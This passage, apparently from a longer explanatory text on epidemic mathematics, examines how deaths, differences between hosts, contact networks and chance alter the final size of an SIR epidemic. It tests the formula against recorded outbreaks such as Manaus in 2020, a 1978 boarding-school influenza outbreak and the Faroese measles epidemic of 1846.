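All of these maxima are below 0.2984 because of the functions Nguyen chose. The same method applied to the square root of S gives a maximum of one third, at R0 = 1.5. Under this rule, the risk to each remaining susceptible host from a given number of infected ones rises as susceptible hosts become scarcer, as might happen if carriers searched for them. The rule also removes the guarantee that some hosts escape infection. The final susceptible fraction is (2/R0 − 1)² for R0 between 1 and 2, and the epidemic infects every host when R0 is 2 or more.

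Nguyen also simulated epidemics on networks of 200 hosts with an average of seven contacts each. The average overshoot peaked at around 0.3 when all hosts had similar numbers of contacts, and at a lower value when the numbers were very unequal. At high transmission rates, however, the overshoot was larger in moderately unequal networks than in even ones. In some epidemics on the most even networks, the overshoot exceeded 0.3 by chance, since the bound comes from equations that leave chance out.

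## How do deaths, differences between hosts and chance change the result?

In the example town, the final-size relation gives 2,032 of the 10,000 people left uninfected when R0 is 2. This number is calculated as if the dead still took up contacts, everybody were equally easy to infect, and chance played no part. If the living meet one another more often as others die, the number who escape infection can fall to zero. Differences in susceptibility usually raise that number. About half of the outbreaks that start from a single case die out by chance after infecting no more than a few people.

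### Two rules for contact when hosts die

Whether the dead protect susceptible people, as the immune do, depends on how an infected person's contacts change as the population shrinks.

Suppose that contacts thin out as people die, so that when half the town is dead an infected person meets half as many others each day. Epidemiologists call this density-dependent transmission. Let N be the fraction of the original population that is still alive. An infected person's contacts have fallen in proportion to N, and a fraction S/N of them are with susceptible people, so that person causes

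βN·(S/N) = βS

new infections a day. N cancels, and the equation for S′ is the same as before. A death and a recovery have the same effect on everybody else, and the final-size relation holds exactly whatever the fatality f. Arino and colleagues prove this for their wider class of models too. The fraction alive at the end is 1 − f·z. If the disease kills half of those it infects, 3,984 of the 7,968 infected townspeople die and 6,016 people are left, including the 2,032 who never caught it. A computer worm that picks addresses at random obeys the same rule even if it destroys its hosts, as the Witty worm did, because it wastes as many probes on dead machines as on repaired ones.

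Now suppose that an infected person meets the same number of people each day however many have died (frequency-dependent transmission). A fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, and nothing cancels:

S′ = −βSI/N

I′ = βSI/N − γI

N′ = −fγI

R0 is still β/γ, since N = 1 at the start. Dividing the equation for S′ by the equation for N′ gives

S′/N′ = (R0/f)·(S/N)

For every 1 per cent fall in the living population, the susceptible population falls by about R0/f per cent. Integrating from S = N = 1 gives

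S = N^(R0/f)

At the end nobody is infected, and the dead make up a fraction f(1 − S) of the original population. So N = 1 − f(1 − S), and the final susceptible fraction satisfies

S = (1 − f(1 − S))^(R0/f)

When f is close to zero, this becomes the standard relation. The next table compares the two rules in the town of 10,000 with R0 = 2.

| Fatality f | Never infected if contacts thin out | Alive at the end if contacts thin out | Never infected if contacts stay constant | Alive at the end if contacts stay constant |
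|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2,032 | 10,000 | 2,032 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,032 | 9,203 | 1,811 | 9,181 |
| 0.5 | 2,032 | 6,016 | 874 | 5,437 |
| 0.9 | 2,032 | 2,829 | 68 | 1,062 |
| 1 | 2,032 | 2,032 | 0 | 0 |

With f = 1 the equation reduces to S = S^R0. For any R0 above 1, its only solutions are S = 1, meaning no epidemic occurs, and S = 0, meaning everyone is infected. A disease with R0 = 1.1 that killed everyone it infected would eventually kill the whole town if contacts stayed constant as people died, but would spare 82 per cent of it if contacts fell.

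The proof that some people escape in the basic model relies on a limit to a susceptible person's total risk. With constant contacts and f = 1, that limit disappears. A susceptible person's daily risk is β times the infected share of the living. Nobody becomes immune, so everyone alive is either susceptible or infected, and the infected share climbs towards 100 per cent even as the number of infected people falls. When only 100 townspeople are left alive, 99 of them are infected. The last susceptible person then faces a risk of roughly 20 per cent a day until all the others have died, and has less than one chance in a thousand of outliving them uninfected.

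If even a small share of infected people recover, they stay alive and take up contacts. At least a fraction 1 − f of the population then survives, so S stays above zero, at no less than (1 − f)^(R0/f). But that fraction may again amount to less than one person. At f = 0.99, the equation gives about one uninfected person in the town.

So the guarantee that uninfected hosts survive depends on an assumption about contact as well as on the mathematics. This assumption is implicit in the basic model.

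Diekmann, De Koeijer and Metz (1996) published the same result in *On the Final Size of Epidemics Within Herds*. Their f, unlike the f used here, is the probability of surviving the infection. Their version doesn't require constant rates. It holds whenever an infected host's risk of dying is proportional, at each moment, to the rate at which it spreads the germ. They think this assumption is reasonable if the germ damages the organs from which the host sheds it, and less so if the damage is elsewhere. Without the assumption, they found no simple formula. They also judged that the two contact rules give similar results unless R0 is only slightly above 1 and the disease kills most of its hosts. That is fair for the death toll, but less so for whether anybody survives. At R0 = 5 and f = 1, about 70 townspeople escape if contacts thin out, and none do if contacts stay constant.

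For other contact rules, there are only upper and lower limits on the uninfected fraction. In *An age-of-infection model with both symptomatic and asymptomatic infections* (2021), it lies between the values that the standard relation gives for R0 and for R0/(1 − f), where f is the higher of the two groups' fatality rates. For R0 = 2 and f = 0.1, the range is 15 to 20 per cent. At f = 0.9, it is practically zero to 20 per cent, which is too wide to be much help for highly fatal diseases.

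### Which rule do real hosts follow?

Diekmann, De Koeijer and Metz were thinking of seals, which keep about the same distance from their neighbours on sandbanks whether the colony is large or small. Earlier research on outbreaks of phocid distemper virus, a relative of canine distemper virus, had also found that R0 did not depend on colony size. Both findings suggest that the number of contacts each seal has does not depend on colony size either.

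Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks*, think it is better to assume that each person's contacts stay constant as the population shrinks for sexually transmitted and mosquito-borne infections too. For airborne germs, they prefer to assume that contacts fall with the population, because people then behave somewhat like molecules in a gas, which collide less often when there are fewer of them.

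They also describe a compromise in which contact takes time. People form temporary pairs, infection passes only within a pair, and newly single people look for partners among other single people. In a dense population, nearly everybody is in a pair, so removing some people hardly changes the number of contacts. In a sparse one, partners are hard to find, and contacts fall in proportion to the population.

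Under this rule, some fraction of hosts always escapes, though it can be tiny, because contacts become less frequent once enough hosts have died. If 90 per cent of the townspeople are in a pair at the start, R0 is 2 and the disease kills everyone it infects, the equations leave about three people in 10,000 uninfected. For a real town, this compromise seems more believable than assuming that contacts stay constant down to the last hundred people.

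Ecologists have asked the same question about whole species. *Do fatal infectious diseases eradicate host species?* (2018) examines which contact rules allow an infection to wipe out its hosts when none recover. If contacts stay constant, extinction depends on the values of the model's parameters. If contacts fall far enough at low density, extinction never occurs. Laboratory experiments on salamander larvae did not settle which kind of rule is right, because a rule that allows extinction and one that rules it out fitted the results equally well. *Times from infection to disease induced death and their influence* (2018) adds that when contacts fall in this way, the hosts avoid extinction however long infected hosts live, although a very infectious disease can still reduce the population drastically.

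Both outcomes occur in wild animals. According to *Infection induced Host Extinction*, many amphibian populations declined catastrophically or died out when the chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and salamanders, first reached them. Heard, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Increased threat of disease as species move towards extinction*, found that disease is a common cause of local declines but an infrequent cause of species-wide declines.

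A germ that infects several species can be more dangerous to each of them. A species that tolerates the infection can keep passing it to another species even after that species has become rare. Sneppen (2017) derived the conditions under which a single epidemic in two species causes an extinction-level collapse in one or both.

### Do deadly infections spread poorly?

A disease that kills quickly shortens the time in which its hosts can infect others, which lowers R0 if nothing else changes. This is why people often say that a very deadly disease cannot spread far. The table above leaves out this effect because it keeps R0 at 2 whatever the fatality.

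Suppose that infected townspeople recover at a rate of 0.1 a day and die at a rate of m a day, with β = 0.2 as before. Then

R0 = 0.2/(0.1 + m)

f = m/(0.1 + m)

With no deaths, R0 is 2. With m = 0.05, the disease kills a third of the hosts it infects and R0 is 1.33, so even with constant contacts about 43 per cent of the town escapes infection. With m = 0.1, it kills half of the hosts it infects, R0 is 1, and there is no epidemic.

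The effect depends on when the disease kills. If the host dies after infecting two others, f can be close to 1 while R0 stays at 2, and the lower rows of the table apply.

Natural selection does not necessarily favour milder strains before the hosts run out. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) showed that, with constant contacts, a germ's evolution can gradually drive both its host population and the germ itself to extinction. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide.

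### When some hosts are easier to infect

In the basic model, people escape infection only by luck. In a real town, some people would also be harder to infect than others, perhaps because an earlier illness left them partly immune or they meet fewer people.

In a model where susceptibility varies, each person has a relative susceptibility x, which averages 1 across the town. Someone with x = 3 is three times as likely as the average person to catch the disease from a given exposure. In the basic model, each person escapes infection in an epidemic of size z with probability exp(−R0·z). For a person with susceptibility x, the probability becomes exp(−x·R0·z). The uninfected fraction is the average of this expression over the town. Kucharski explains this step in *Theoretical background*, part of the documentation for a software package that computes final sizes.

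To take the average one needs to know how susceptibility varies. Most researchers choose a gamma distribution, partly because it makes the algebra easy. Its spread is usually given as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When that is 1, the distribution has the simple density exp(−x). About 39 per cent of people are then less than half as susceptible as the average, and 5 per cent are more than three times as susceptible. The uninfected fraction is

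1 − z = ∫ exp(−x)·exp(−x·R0·z) dx = 1/(1 + R0·z)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Multiplying out gives

(1 − z)(1 + R0·z) = 1

z·(R0 − 1 − R0·z) = 0

z = 1 − 1/R0

apart from the solution z = 0, in which no epidemic occurs. For R0 = 2 the final size is 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when everybody is equally susceptible.

The epidemic infects the most susceptible people early. By the end, someone with x = 3 has a 95 per cent chance of having caught the disease, and someone with x = 0.1 has a chance of about 10 per cent. Those who remain uninfected are on average half as susceptible as the original population, so few highly susceptible people are left even though many people are still uninfected. The herd immunity threshold also falls. At R0 = 2, the epidemic peaks once 29 per cent of people have caught the disease, compared with 50 per cent if everyone were equally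 susceptible.

Differences in the number of contacts have a stronger effect, because a person with many contacts is more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. The last row of this table uses Bootsma and colleagues' formulas with the same coefficient of variation.

| Population, R0 = 2 | Herd immunity threshold | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| All hosts alike | 50% | 80% |
| Unequal susceptibility, coefficient of variation 1 | 29% | 50% |
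| Unequal contacts, coefficient of variation 1 | 21% | 38% |

*Role of genetic heterogeneity in determining the epidemiological severity of H1N1 influenza* notes that mathematicians have proved that unequal susceptibility always makes the epidemic smaller if the average susceptibility is the same. The size of the reduction depends on more than the coefficient of variation. Suppose that a fifth of the townspeople are three times as susceptible as the average and the rest are half as susceptible. The coefficient of variation is again 1, and at R0 = 2 the final size is 51 per cent, almost the same as with the gamma distribution. At R0 = 10, however, only about 55 townspeople remain uninfected, compared with 1,000 with the gamma distribution. In the gamma case, many people are nearly impossible to infect, and they make up most of those who escape a highly contagious disease.

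*Final Size of an Epidemic for a Two-Group SIR Model* (Magal, Seydi and Webb, 2016) proves that some members of each group escape infection even when the two groups can infect only each other, as people and mosquitoes do. Such an epidemic can be less regular than one in the basic model, because infections may at first fall in one group while they rise in the other.

### The dispute over Covid-19

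These formulas mattered politically in 2020, when some politicians were interested in reaching herd immunity through infection. If that required infecting two thirds of a country's people, the losses would be enormous. If a fifth was enough, most of the necessary infections might already have happened by the end of the first wave.

Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, derived the threshold for a model that Gabriela Gomes and other colleagues had applied to Covid-19. If ν (nu) is the coefficient of variation, the threshold is

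1 − R0^(−1/(1 + ν²))

when susceptibility varies, and

1 − R0^(−1/(1 + 2ν²))

when the number of contacts varies. In an example that Montalbán and colleagues give, with R0 = 3, the threshold falls from 67 per cent in a uniform population to below 20 per cent when ν reaches 2. *On SIR-type epidemiological models and population heterogeneity effects* (2022) obtains a smaller but still large reduction, from 60–75 per cent to 26–50 per cent, for R0 between 2.5 and 4 and coefficients of variation between 1 and about 1.4.

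Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, took a more cautious approach, dividing the population by age and social activity. They found that the population could reach herd immunity when about 40 per cent had been infected. They also warned of a second wave if governments eased very strict measures too quickly.

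Critics accepted that variation lowers the threshold but doubted that anyone could say by how much. In *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) describe the effect as "almost impossible to measure or quantify". They show that, for modelling purposes, variable susceptibility is equivalent to making some fraction of the population completely immune from the start. In the town with R0 = 2 and a coefficient of variation of 1, for example, 37 per cent immunity among otherwise identical people would give the same final size, 50 per cent, provided that R0 is still 2 with the immune people included.

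The size of the effect is hard to estimate from early case counts. An epidemic slows when it has infected the most susceptible people, but also when frightened people stay at home or a government closes the schools. A modeller who attributes too much of the slowdown to immunity will set the herd immunity threshold too low. Bootsma and colleagues, who derived the same formulas, warn of "serious and subtle difficulties" in using early data to predict when it will be reached.

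Laboratory experiments can measure variation more directly. *Prior exposure to pathogens augments host heterogeneity in susceptibility* estimates gamma distributions from dose-response experiments, in which researchers expose hosts to known amounts of a germ and count how many become infected. But researchers can rarely expose people to measured doses of a dangerous new virus, and such an experiment would not measure how often people meet others.

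The formulas also assume that somebody who had few contacts in March will have few in October. If contacts shift between people over time, those who escaped the first wave by staying at home may be the most exposed in the next. *Basic concepts for the Kermack and McKendrick model with static heterogeneity* (2023) provides a mathematical basis for the Covid-19 calculations, but concludes that understanding real epidemic waves would require including differences that change over time.

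Bootsma and colleagues add that a population with many kinds of host may not have a single threshold, because the point at which infections start to decline can depend on which hosts caught the disease first. They also mention a model with households in which differences between hosts raise the threshold instead of lowering it.

The claim that variation reduces the final size is therefore well supported, but the low threshold estimates for Covid-19 depended on values of ν that nobody had measured reliably. Even if the threshold had been 20 per cent, infections would not have stopped there, because the epidemic would have overshot it.

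### Contact networks

In the basic model, an infected person can meet anybody. In a contact network, infection spreads only along particular links, such as those between relatives or colleagues, which changes who escapes infection and why.

Miller's method of deciding in advance who would infect whom works here too. If we erase every link that the infection would not cross, the people still connected to the first case are the ones who catch the disease. The physicist Mark Newman used this idea in 2002 to calculate final sizes for random networks with any distribution of contacts. In a large network above the epidemic threshold, one connected part contains a substantial share of the population and all the others are tiny. The size of the large part is the final size of a major outbreak.

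Take a network in which half the people have one contact and half have five, linked at random, and suppose that the infection crosses a link with probability 0.6. Let u be the probability that a person does not catch the disease through a given link. People with five contacts account for five sixths of all link ends, so the neighbour at the other end has five contacts with probability 5/6 and one contact with probability 1/6. Infection fails to arrive through the link if it would not cross, or if it would cross but the neighbour escapes infection through all of his or her other links:

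u = 0.4 + 0.6·(1/6 + (5/6)·u⁴)

The solution below 1 is u = 0.544. A person with one contact has a 54 per cent chance (u) of escaping infection, and a person with five contacts has a 5 per cent chance (u⁵). About 30 per cent of the population escapes.

On a network, R0 alone does not determine how many people escape infection. After the first case, a newly infected person in this network has on average 3.33 contacts besides the one who infected them, and infects 0.6 × 3.33 = 2 of them. R0 is therefore 2, but the final size is 70 per cent instead of 80. If everybody had exactly three contacts, R0 = 2 would require the infection to cross every link, and the whole connected population would catch it.

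Researchers who compare populations with different amounts of inequality have to decide what to hold constant. Leibenzon and Assaf (2023), in *Heterogeneity can markedly increase final outbreak size in the SIR model*, kept the average number of contacts and the ratio β/γ fixed while making the numbers of contacts more unequal. When β/γ was high, inequality made the outbreak smaller. When it was below about 1.65, some inequality made the outbreak larger. (That critical value is for networks with very many contacts per person, and it rises to about 1.84 when people have 20 contacts on average.)

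Well-connected people catch the disease early and pass it on to many others, so infections peak higher but the wave is shorter. At low transmission rates the higher peak outweighs the shorter duration, so greater inequality increases the total number infected until the network is so unequal that the infection rarely reaches people with few contacts. This is consistent with the lower final sizes in the table above, which keeps R0 at 2. Leibenzon and Assaf call β/γ the basic reproduction number, but an early case in an unequal network infects more people than that ratio suggests, so raising inequality in their model also raises R0.

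### How often an outbreak dies out by chance

An outbreak with R0 = 2 grows on average, but the first patient might recover before infecting anyone. We can calculate the chance that the outbreak dies out early for the simple SIR model, where a constant removal rate means infection lengths follow an exponential distribution.

The first patient infects others at a rate of 0.2 a day and leaves the infected group at a rate of 0.1 a day, so with probability 2/3 an infection comes first and with probability 1/3 the removal does. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections starting from one person dies out. If removal comes first, the chain is over. If an infection comes first, there are two infected people, and both of their chains must die out, which happens with probability q². (The first patient counts as a new case again because, with a constant removal rate, time already spent ill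 makes no difference.) So

q = 1/3 + (2/3)·q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/2, and the smaller one is correct when R0 is above 1. Half of all outbreaks that start from a single case therefore die out early, after infecting two people on average, including the first. In general, q = 1/R0 when R0 is above 1.

The length of infections didn't affect the final size in a well-mixed population, but it does affect this probability. If every patient is infectious for exactly ten days, the number of people each infects follows a Poisson distribution and q satisfies

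q = exp(−R0·(1 − q))

This is the final-size relation with q in place of the uninfected fraction, so only 20 per cent of outbreaks die out early. Super-spreaders raise this share. In each of the following three patterns, R0 is 2 and an outbreak that takes off infects 80 per cent of a large town.

| Pattern of infection | Probability that one case leads to no major outbreak |
|---|---|
| Constant removal rate | 50% |
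| Everyone infectious for exactly ten days | 20% |
| One patient in ten infects 20 people on average, the rest infect nobody | 92% |

More first cases make early extinction much less likely. With a constant removal rate, the chains of infection from five independent cases all die out early with probability 1/32, and those from ten with probability 1/1,024. *A Law of Large Numbers for SIR on the Stochastic Block Model* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for random networks made up of groups. If the number of first cases stays fixed as the network grows, the probability of a major outbreak approaches the probability that the early chains of infection survive. If that number grows without limit and R0 is above 1, the probability of a major outbreak approaches 1.

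Once an outbreak is large, chance has little effect on its size. In the example town, a major outbreak with a constant removal rate usually infects within about 200 people of the predicted 7,968. The average over all outbreaks that start from one case is about 4,000, but almost no outbreak is that size. The possible results are even further apart for a disease that kills everyone it infects and spreads through constant contacts, because one introduction would either kill a few people or destroy the town. Doctors can easily miss small outbreaks, so historical records consist mostly of major ones.

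## Do recorded epidemics end where the formula says?

The final-size relation is hard to test because some value of R0 will fit almost any result. If 67 per cent of a population catches a disease, solving the relation backwards gives

R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z = −ln(0.33)/0.67 ≈ 1.7

A modeller who estimates R0 as 1.7 from an epidemic's final size, then puts 1.7 into the formula, will get back the same 67 per cent. A fair test needs an estimate of R0 from other evidence, such as how fast cases grew at the start.

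Testing the formula also requires a closed population with little earlier immunity and little change in behaviour, because immunity, isolation and precautions all protect people in ways the basic model leaves out. The count of infections must include mild ones, since the formula covers everyone who catches the disease and doctors mostly count people who feel ill.

Few outbreaks meet all these conditions. In 1971, influenza reached Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island whose 284 inhabitants lived in one village and rarely met outsiders. The population was unusually closed, but the islanders' immunity didn't last. *Explaining rapid reinfections in multiple-wave influenza outbreaks* uses the epidemic as a case study of people catching the same disease again within a short time.

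### Manaus, 2020

Manaus, a city of more than two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 13 March 2020. The epidemic peaked in early May, with 4.5-fold excess mortality. Cases then kept falling even though the authorities relaxed restrictions, which raised the question of whether the city had reached herd immunity.

Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested monthly samples of donated blood for antibodies to the virus. Earlier research had estimated R0 at 2.5 to 3.0 in the surrounding state, for which the formula gives a final size of 89 to 94 per cent.

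After correction for test errors and for the age and sex of donors, the share of people with antibodies was 5 per cent in April, 45 per cent in May and 53 per cent in June. The share of donors who tested positive then fell, to 26 per cent in October. The number of people who have ever been infected can't fall, so the test was missing old infections. In patients who gave blood twice, antibody levels halved about every 106 days.

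Buss and colleagues therefore added a correction for fading antibodies. They assumed that a recovered person's chance of starting to test negative declined exponentially with each month since recovery. They chose the rate that gave the fewest new infections in July and August without making the cumulative total fall. With this correction, they estimated that 66 per cent of the city had been infected by July and 76 per cent by October.

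This correction assumes that the epidemic had nearly stopped by July. That is a problem for a test of the final size, because the estimate of how many people caught the virus depends partly on an assumption about when they stopped catching it. Buss and colleagues advised caution with the results. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for October, 67 to 98 per cent, includes the formula's prediction as well as much lower figures.

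Blood donors also differ from other residents. They were aged 16 to 69 and disproportionately male, and the blood bank turned away people with a recent diagnosis of Covid-19. Buss and colleagues thought that donors might understate infection among adults of their age, but that children and older people had probably caught the virus less often. In June, a survey of 250 people from randomly chosen households found antibodies in only 14 per cent. It used a less sensitive test and was too small to represent the city, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap between 14 and 53 per cent is still a concern.

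The same researchers estimated that 29 per cent of people in São Paulo had caught the virus by October, although R0 was similar in both cities. Comparing deaths alone would have hidden the difference in infections. Confirmed deaths per million were almost equal, at 1,193 in Manaus and 1,070 in São Paulo, because São Paulo's older population was more likely to die if infected.

### Did the overshoot match?

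Nguyen and colleagues used the Manaus data to check their formula for the overshoot, the share of the population infected after the peak. They took R0 from the highest early value of the effective reproduction number, about 2.3 in mid-March. With that R0, the formula predicts an overshoot of about 29 per cent. To measure the actual overshoot, they placed the peak in late April, when the effective reproduction number first fell to 1, and the end of the wave in mid-August. By their reading of the corrected antibody data, 36 per cent of the city had caught the virus by the peak and another 30 per cent caught it afterwards.

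The match between 29 and 30 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted overshoot lies between 27 and 30 per cent for every R0 from 1.7 to 3, so almost any plausible estimate of R0 would have matched. The totals at the peak and at the end, which depend more strongly on R0, don't match at all.

| | Infected by the peak | Infected after the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
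| Manaus, first wave | 36% | 30% | 66% |
| Basic model, R0 = 2.3 | 57% | 30% | 86% |
| Basic model with transmission 30% lower throughout | 38% | 27% | 64% |
| Unequal susceptibility, R0 = 2.3, coefficient of variation 0.9 | 37% | 24% | 61% |

The basic model overestimates the number infected by about 20 per cent of the population at both points. Cutting transmission by 30 per cent, which lowers the reproduction number to 1.6, brings the model much closer to the data, as does adding moderate variation in susceptibility. These data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

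There is separate evidence that precautions mattered. The authorities introduced restrictions in mid- to late March, and people began keeping further apart at about the same time. Buss and colleagues estimated that between 5 and 46 per cent of the population had been infected when the effective reproduction number fell below 1. Even the top of that range is below the 57 per cent needed for herd immunity in a uniform population with R0 = 2.3. Nguyen and colleagues treated the epidemic as practically unmitigated for their calculation, and called their analysis rudimentary.

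### The second wave in Manaus

A second large wave peaked around New Year 2021, as a new variant, Gamma, emerged. If 76 per cent of the city had been permanently immune in October, an infected person would have infected on average only 0.24 × 2.3 = 0.55 others at R0 = 2.3, or 0.72 at R0 = 3. Both figures are below 1, so no large wave could have started. A variant able to infect only the remaining 24 per cent would have needed an R0 above 4.2 to spread.

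So at least one of the assumptions was wrong. The October estimate may have been too high, people may have lost their immunity, the variant may have been able to infect people who were immune to earlier strains, or it may have spread much more easily.

Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, studied 6,734 blood donors, of whom 2,747 had given blood more than once. They looked for large rises in antibodies between donations. The number of suspected Covid-19 hospitalizations per infection was about 4.1 times higher at the second peak than at the first. They suggested that the Gamma variant might have spread more easily, or that people at higher risk had stopped taking precautions. But they stopped counting donors as at risk after their first positive result, so their estimates don't show how much of the second wave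 consisted of reinfections.

*Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* uses a model to estimate that 77 per cent of Manaus had caught the virus by May 2021, after both waves. If so, either the earlier figure of 76 per cent was too high or the second wave consisted mostly of reinfections. The later estimate has its own weakness, because hospitals elsewhere in the state sent most of their critical patients to the city.

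In the SIR model, the final size is the total number of hosts ever infected. Manaus has a final size only if we stop counting in mid-August 2020, and we choose that date by looking at the data, not from the model.

### The boarding-school outbreak of 1978

In January 1978, influenza spread through an English boarding school for boys, and 512 of the 763 pupils fell ill within about two weeks. The *British Medical Journal* published a graph of how many were in bed each day, and the outbreak became a standard textbook example of the SIR model, which closely fits the daily counts.

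Li's *An Epidemic Enigma* pointed out that the textbooks had not checked the total number of boys infected. The models that fit the daily numbers predict that about 730 boys, or 96 per cent, would catch influenza, but the journal report gave 67 per cent.

One possible reason is that the modellers treated boys in bed as the infectious group. A boy has probably already infected others by the time he feels ill enough to go to bed, and he meets fewer people once he is there. *The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak* (Avilov, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which each boy is infectious for a fixed time, then goes to bed and infects nobody else. This model reproduced the number in bed, the number convalescing and the total who fell ill.

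In the best fit, boys were infectious for just under two days, R0 was 8.1, and about 249 boys were immune from the start. Practically every susceptible boy caught the disease. With 514 of the 763 boys susceptible, the reproduction number at the start was 8.1 × 514/763, or about 5.5, and the final-size relation would leave about two of them uninfected. On this account, nearly all of the 251 boys who stayed well were already immune, and almost none escaped infection through the mechanism of the SIR model.

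It isn't clear what could have protected so many. The school had vaccinated 630 boys the previous October, but the vaccine had no component against this type of influenza, which had not circulated widely for 15 to 20 years. Avilov and colleagues thought the vaccine might have given some cross-protection. They also suggested the "immune" boys in their model might represent boys whom the school's layout had sheltered. The youngest 113 lived in a junior house and the rest in ten houses of about 60, so an outbreak could have ended in one house before reaching everybody in it.

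Their model could also fit the data reasonably well with no initial immunity, although a simplified version could not. Tverskoi and Rempala (2025), in *Model fit vs. predictive reliability*, raise concerns about the model's complexity, the risk of overfitting and the unusually high R0. With only 14 days of data, a flexible model can fit well even if its assumptions are wrong.

A simpler possibility is that some boys caught influenza without falling ill. The figure of 512 counts only boys who became ill. If 30 per cent of infections had caused no illness, 730 infections would have produced about 512 illnesses, and the basic model's total would have been right. Neither the daily numbers nor the total can rule this out.

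The same outbreak therefore supports very different values of R0. The value is 1.7 if calculated from the 67 per cent who fell ill, about 3.3 if the true final size was 96 per cent, and 8.1 in the best fit by Avilov and colleagues. Only the first two values would leave a noticeable number of boys uninfected by chance.

Other closed communities had similar totals. In *'Red 'flu'*, Belbin and Smithson compared vaccinated and unvaccinated girls in an influenza outbreak at a boarding school in February 1978, and found that 61 per cent of one group and 71 per cent of the other fell ill. Avilov and colleagues also mention an outbreak at the United States Air Force Academy in which 3,280 cadets, or 76 per cent, became ill over nine days. The basic formula gives totals of 61 to 76 per cent for R0 between about 1.5 and 1.9. Those values are plausible for pandemic influenza, but they are calculated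 from the totals, so the agreement doesn't test the formula.

### Measles in Greenland and the Faroe Islands

Measles, which spreads much more easily than influenza, reached southern Greenland in 1951. The subtitle of the original medical report, *An epidemic of measles in southern Greenland, 1951* (Christensen, Schmidt and colleagues, 1953), describes the population as "virgin soil", meaning that earlier epidemics had left it no immunity. *Analysis of the Incubation Period for Measles in the Epidemic in Greenland* treats the epidemic as one in which almost all susceptible people caught the disease.

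At R0 = 12, the low end of the traditional range for measles, the formula predicts that 0.03 people in a community of 5,000 would remain uninfected.

But Greenland is a poor test of the formula, because any R0 above about 9 would also leave fewer than one person in 5,000 uninfected. A model in which infected people never recovered and kept infecting others would do the same. When nearly everybody catches a disease, we can't tell from the final size whether recovery would have left some people uninfected had the disease been less contagious.

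Peter Panum, a physician who went to the Faroe Islands to study the measles epidemic of 1846, wrote of 6,000 cases there in a passage that Hektoen International (2021) quotes. He gave the islands' population as 7,782, so more than 1,700 people did not fall ill. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, therefore exaggerate when they write that measles infected the entire Faroese population within months. They make the same claim about Greenland and about Fiji in 1875.

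Panum's observations explain many of these cases. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *A natural experiment*, a dozen villages escaped by quarantining themselves from villages with known infections. People older than 65 also seemed immune, apparently because they had caught measles in an earlier outbreak. At least 102 people died, under 2 per cent of those who fell ill.

Solving the final-size relation for R0 using the Faroese total, and ignoring the quarantines and the old people's immunity, gives 1.9. That is the right order of magnitude for influenza but far too low for measles. At R0 = 12, the model would leave 0.05 of a person uninfected in a well-mixed population of 7,782 with no earlier immunity, so the kind of chance in the SIR model explains almost none of the 1,700 people who escaped infection.

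A 1999 Dutch outbreak that began at an orthodox reformed elementary school, where only 7 per cent of pupils had received the measles vaccine, gives a similar result on a smaller scale. *Measles outbreak in a community with very low vaccine coverage, the Netherlands* (van den Hof, Meffre and colleagues, 2001) reports on 255 pupils and 327 members of their households, of whom 37 per cent fell ill. None of the 25 vaccinated pupils had symptoms. The rate was 88 per cent among the youngest pupils, who had not been exposed to earlier epidemics, and zero among the oldest, so the average of 37 per cent is almost useless for estimating how contagious measles is.

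### Why a good fit is not enough

Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06, and their curve fit the deaths well. They used an approximation that gives a symmetrical bell-shaped curve with adjustable height, width and peak date. Such a curve can match almost any outbreak that rises and falls once at similar speeds, whatever causes the fall.

Seasonal change may explain much of the decline of the plague epidemic in Bombay. The mathematician Nicolas Bacaër reappraised the fit in 2012 and noted that plague returned to the city every year in a regular seasonal pattern. He also found that a model with constant rates needed unrealistic values to match the deaths. A plague epidemic can decline because conditions worsen for rats, fleas or the germ, even if plenty of susceptible hosts remain.

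A 1911 measles outbreak on the Pacific island of Rotuma illustrates the same difficulty. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* compares three models of why so many islanders died. In some of them, measles weakens the immune system and leaves people vulnerable to fatal gut infections. All three models reproduced the wave of deaths well, so the researchers could not use it to choose between them. They preferred the models with weakened immunity because their values for measles itself agreed better with modern estimates.

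Outside evidence also exposed the problem with the boarding-school models, which matched the number of boys in bed but not the total number of cases. Li later argued in a talk, *Modeling for a purpose*, that modellers should check a fitted model against data they did not use to fit it. The final size can serve as such a check if modellers have not already used it to estimate R0.

### Separating luck from protection

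In the basic model, the people who escape infection are a random sample of the population. If immunity, isolation or treatment protected them, they are more likely to have an age, a village or a medicine in common. Knowing who escaped, as well as how many, therefore helps explain why they did.

Age and place account for much of the pattern in the Faroes and the Dutch school. In another boarding-school influenza epidemic, a drug probably protected one group of boys. Rose (1980) reported in *The use of amantadine and influenza vaccine* that none of the 31 boys in one house who took the antiviral amantadine caught influenza, while 30 per cent of the rest of the school went to the sickbays. If each of the 31 had independently faced a 30 per cent risk, the chance that all would escape was about 1 in 60,000. Influenza cases tend to cluster by house, so the true chance was higher, but luck is still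 an unlikely explanation.

The girls' school comes closest to the pattern that luck would produce. Belbin and Smithson found that neither a girl's age nor the size of her form affected her chance of falling ill. Roughly a third of the girls escaped illness, and no obvious group was safe. But symptomless infections or hidden differences in immunity could have produced the same result.

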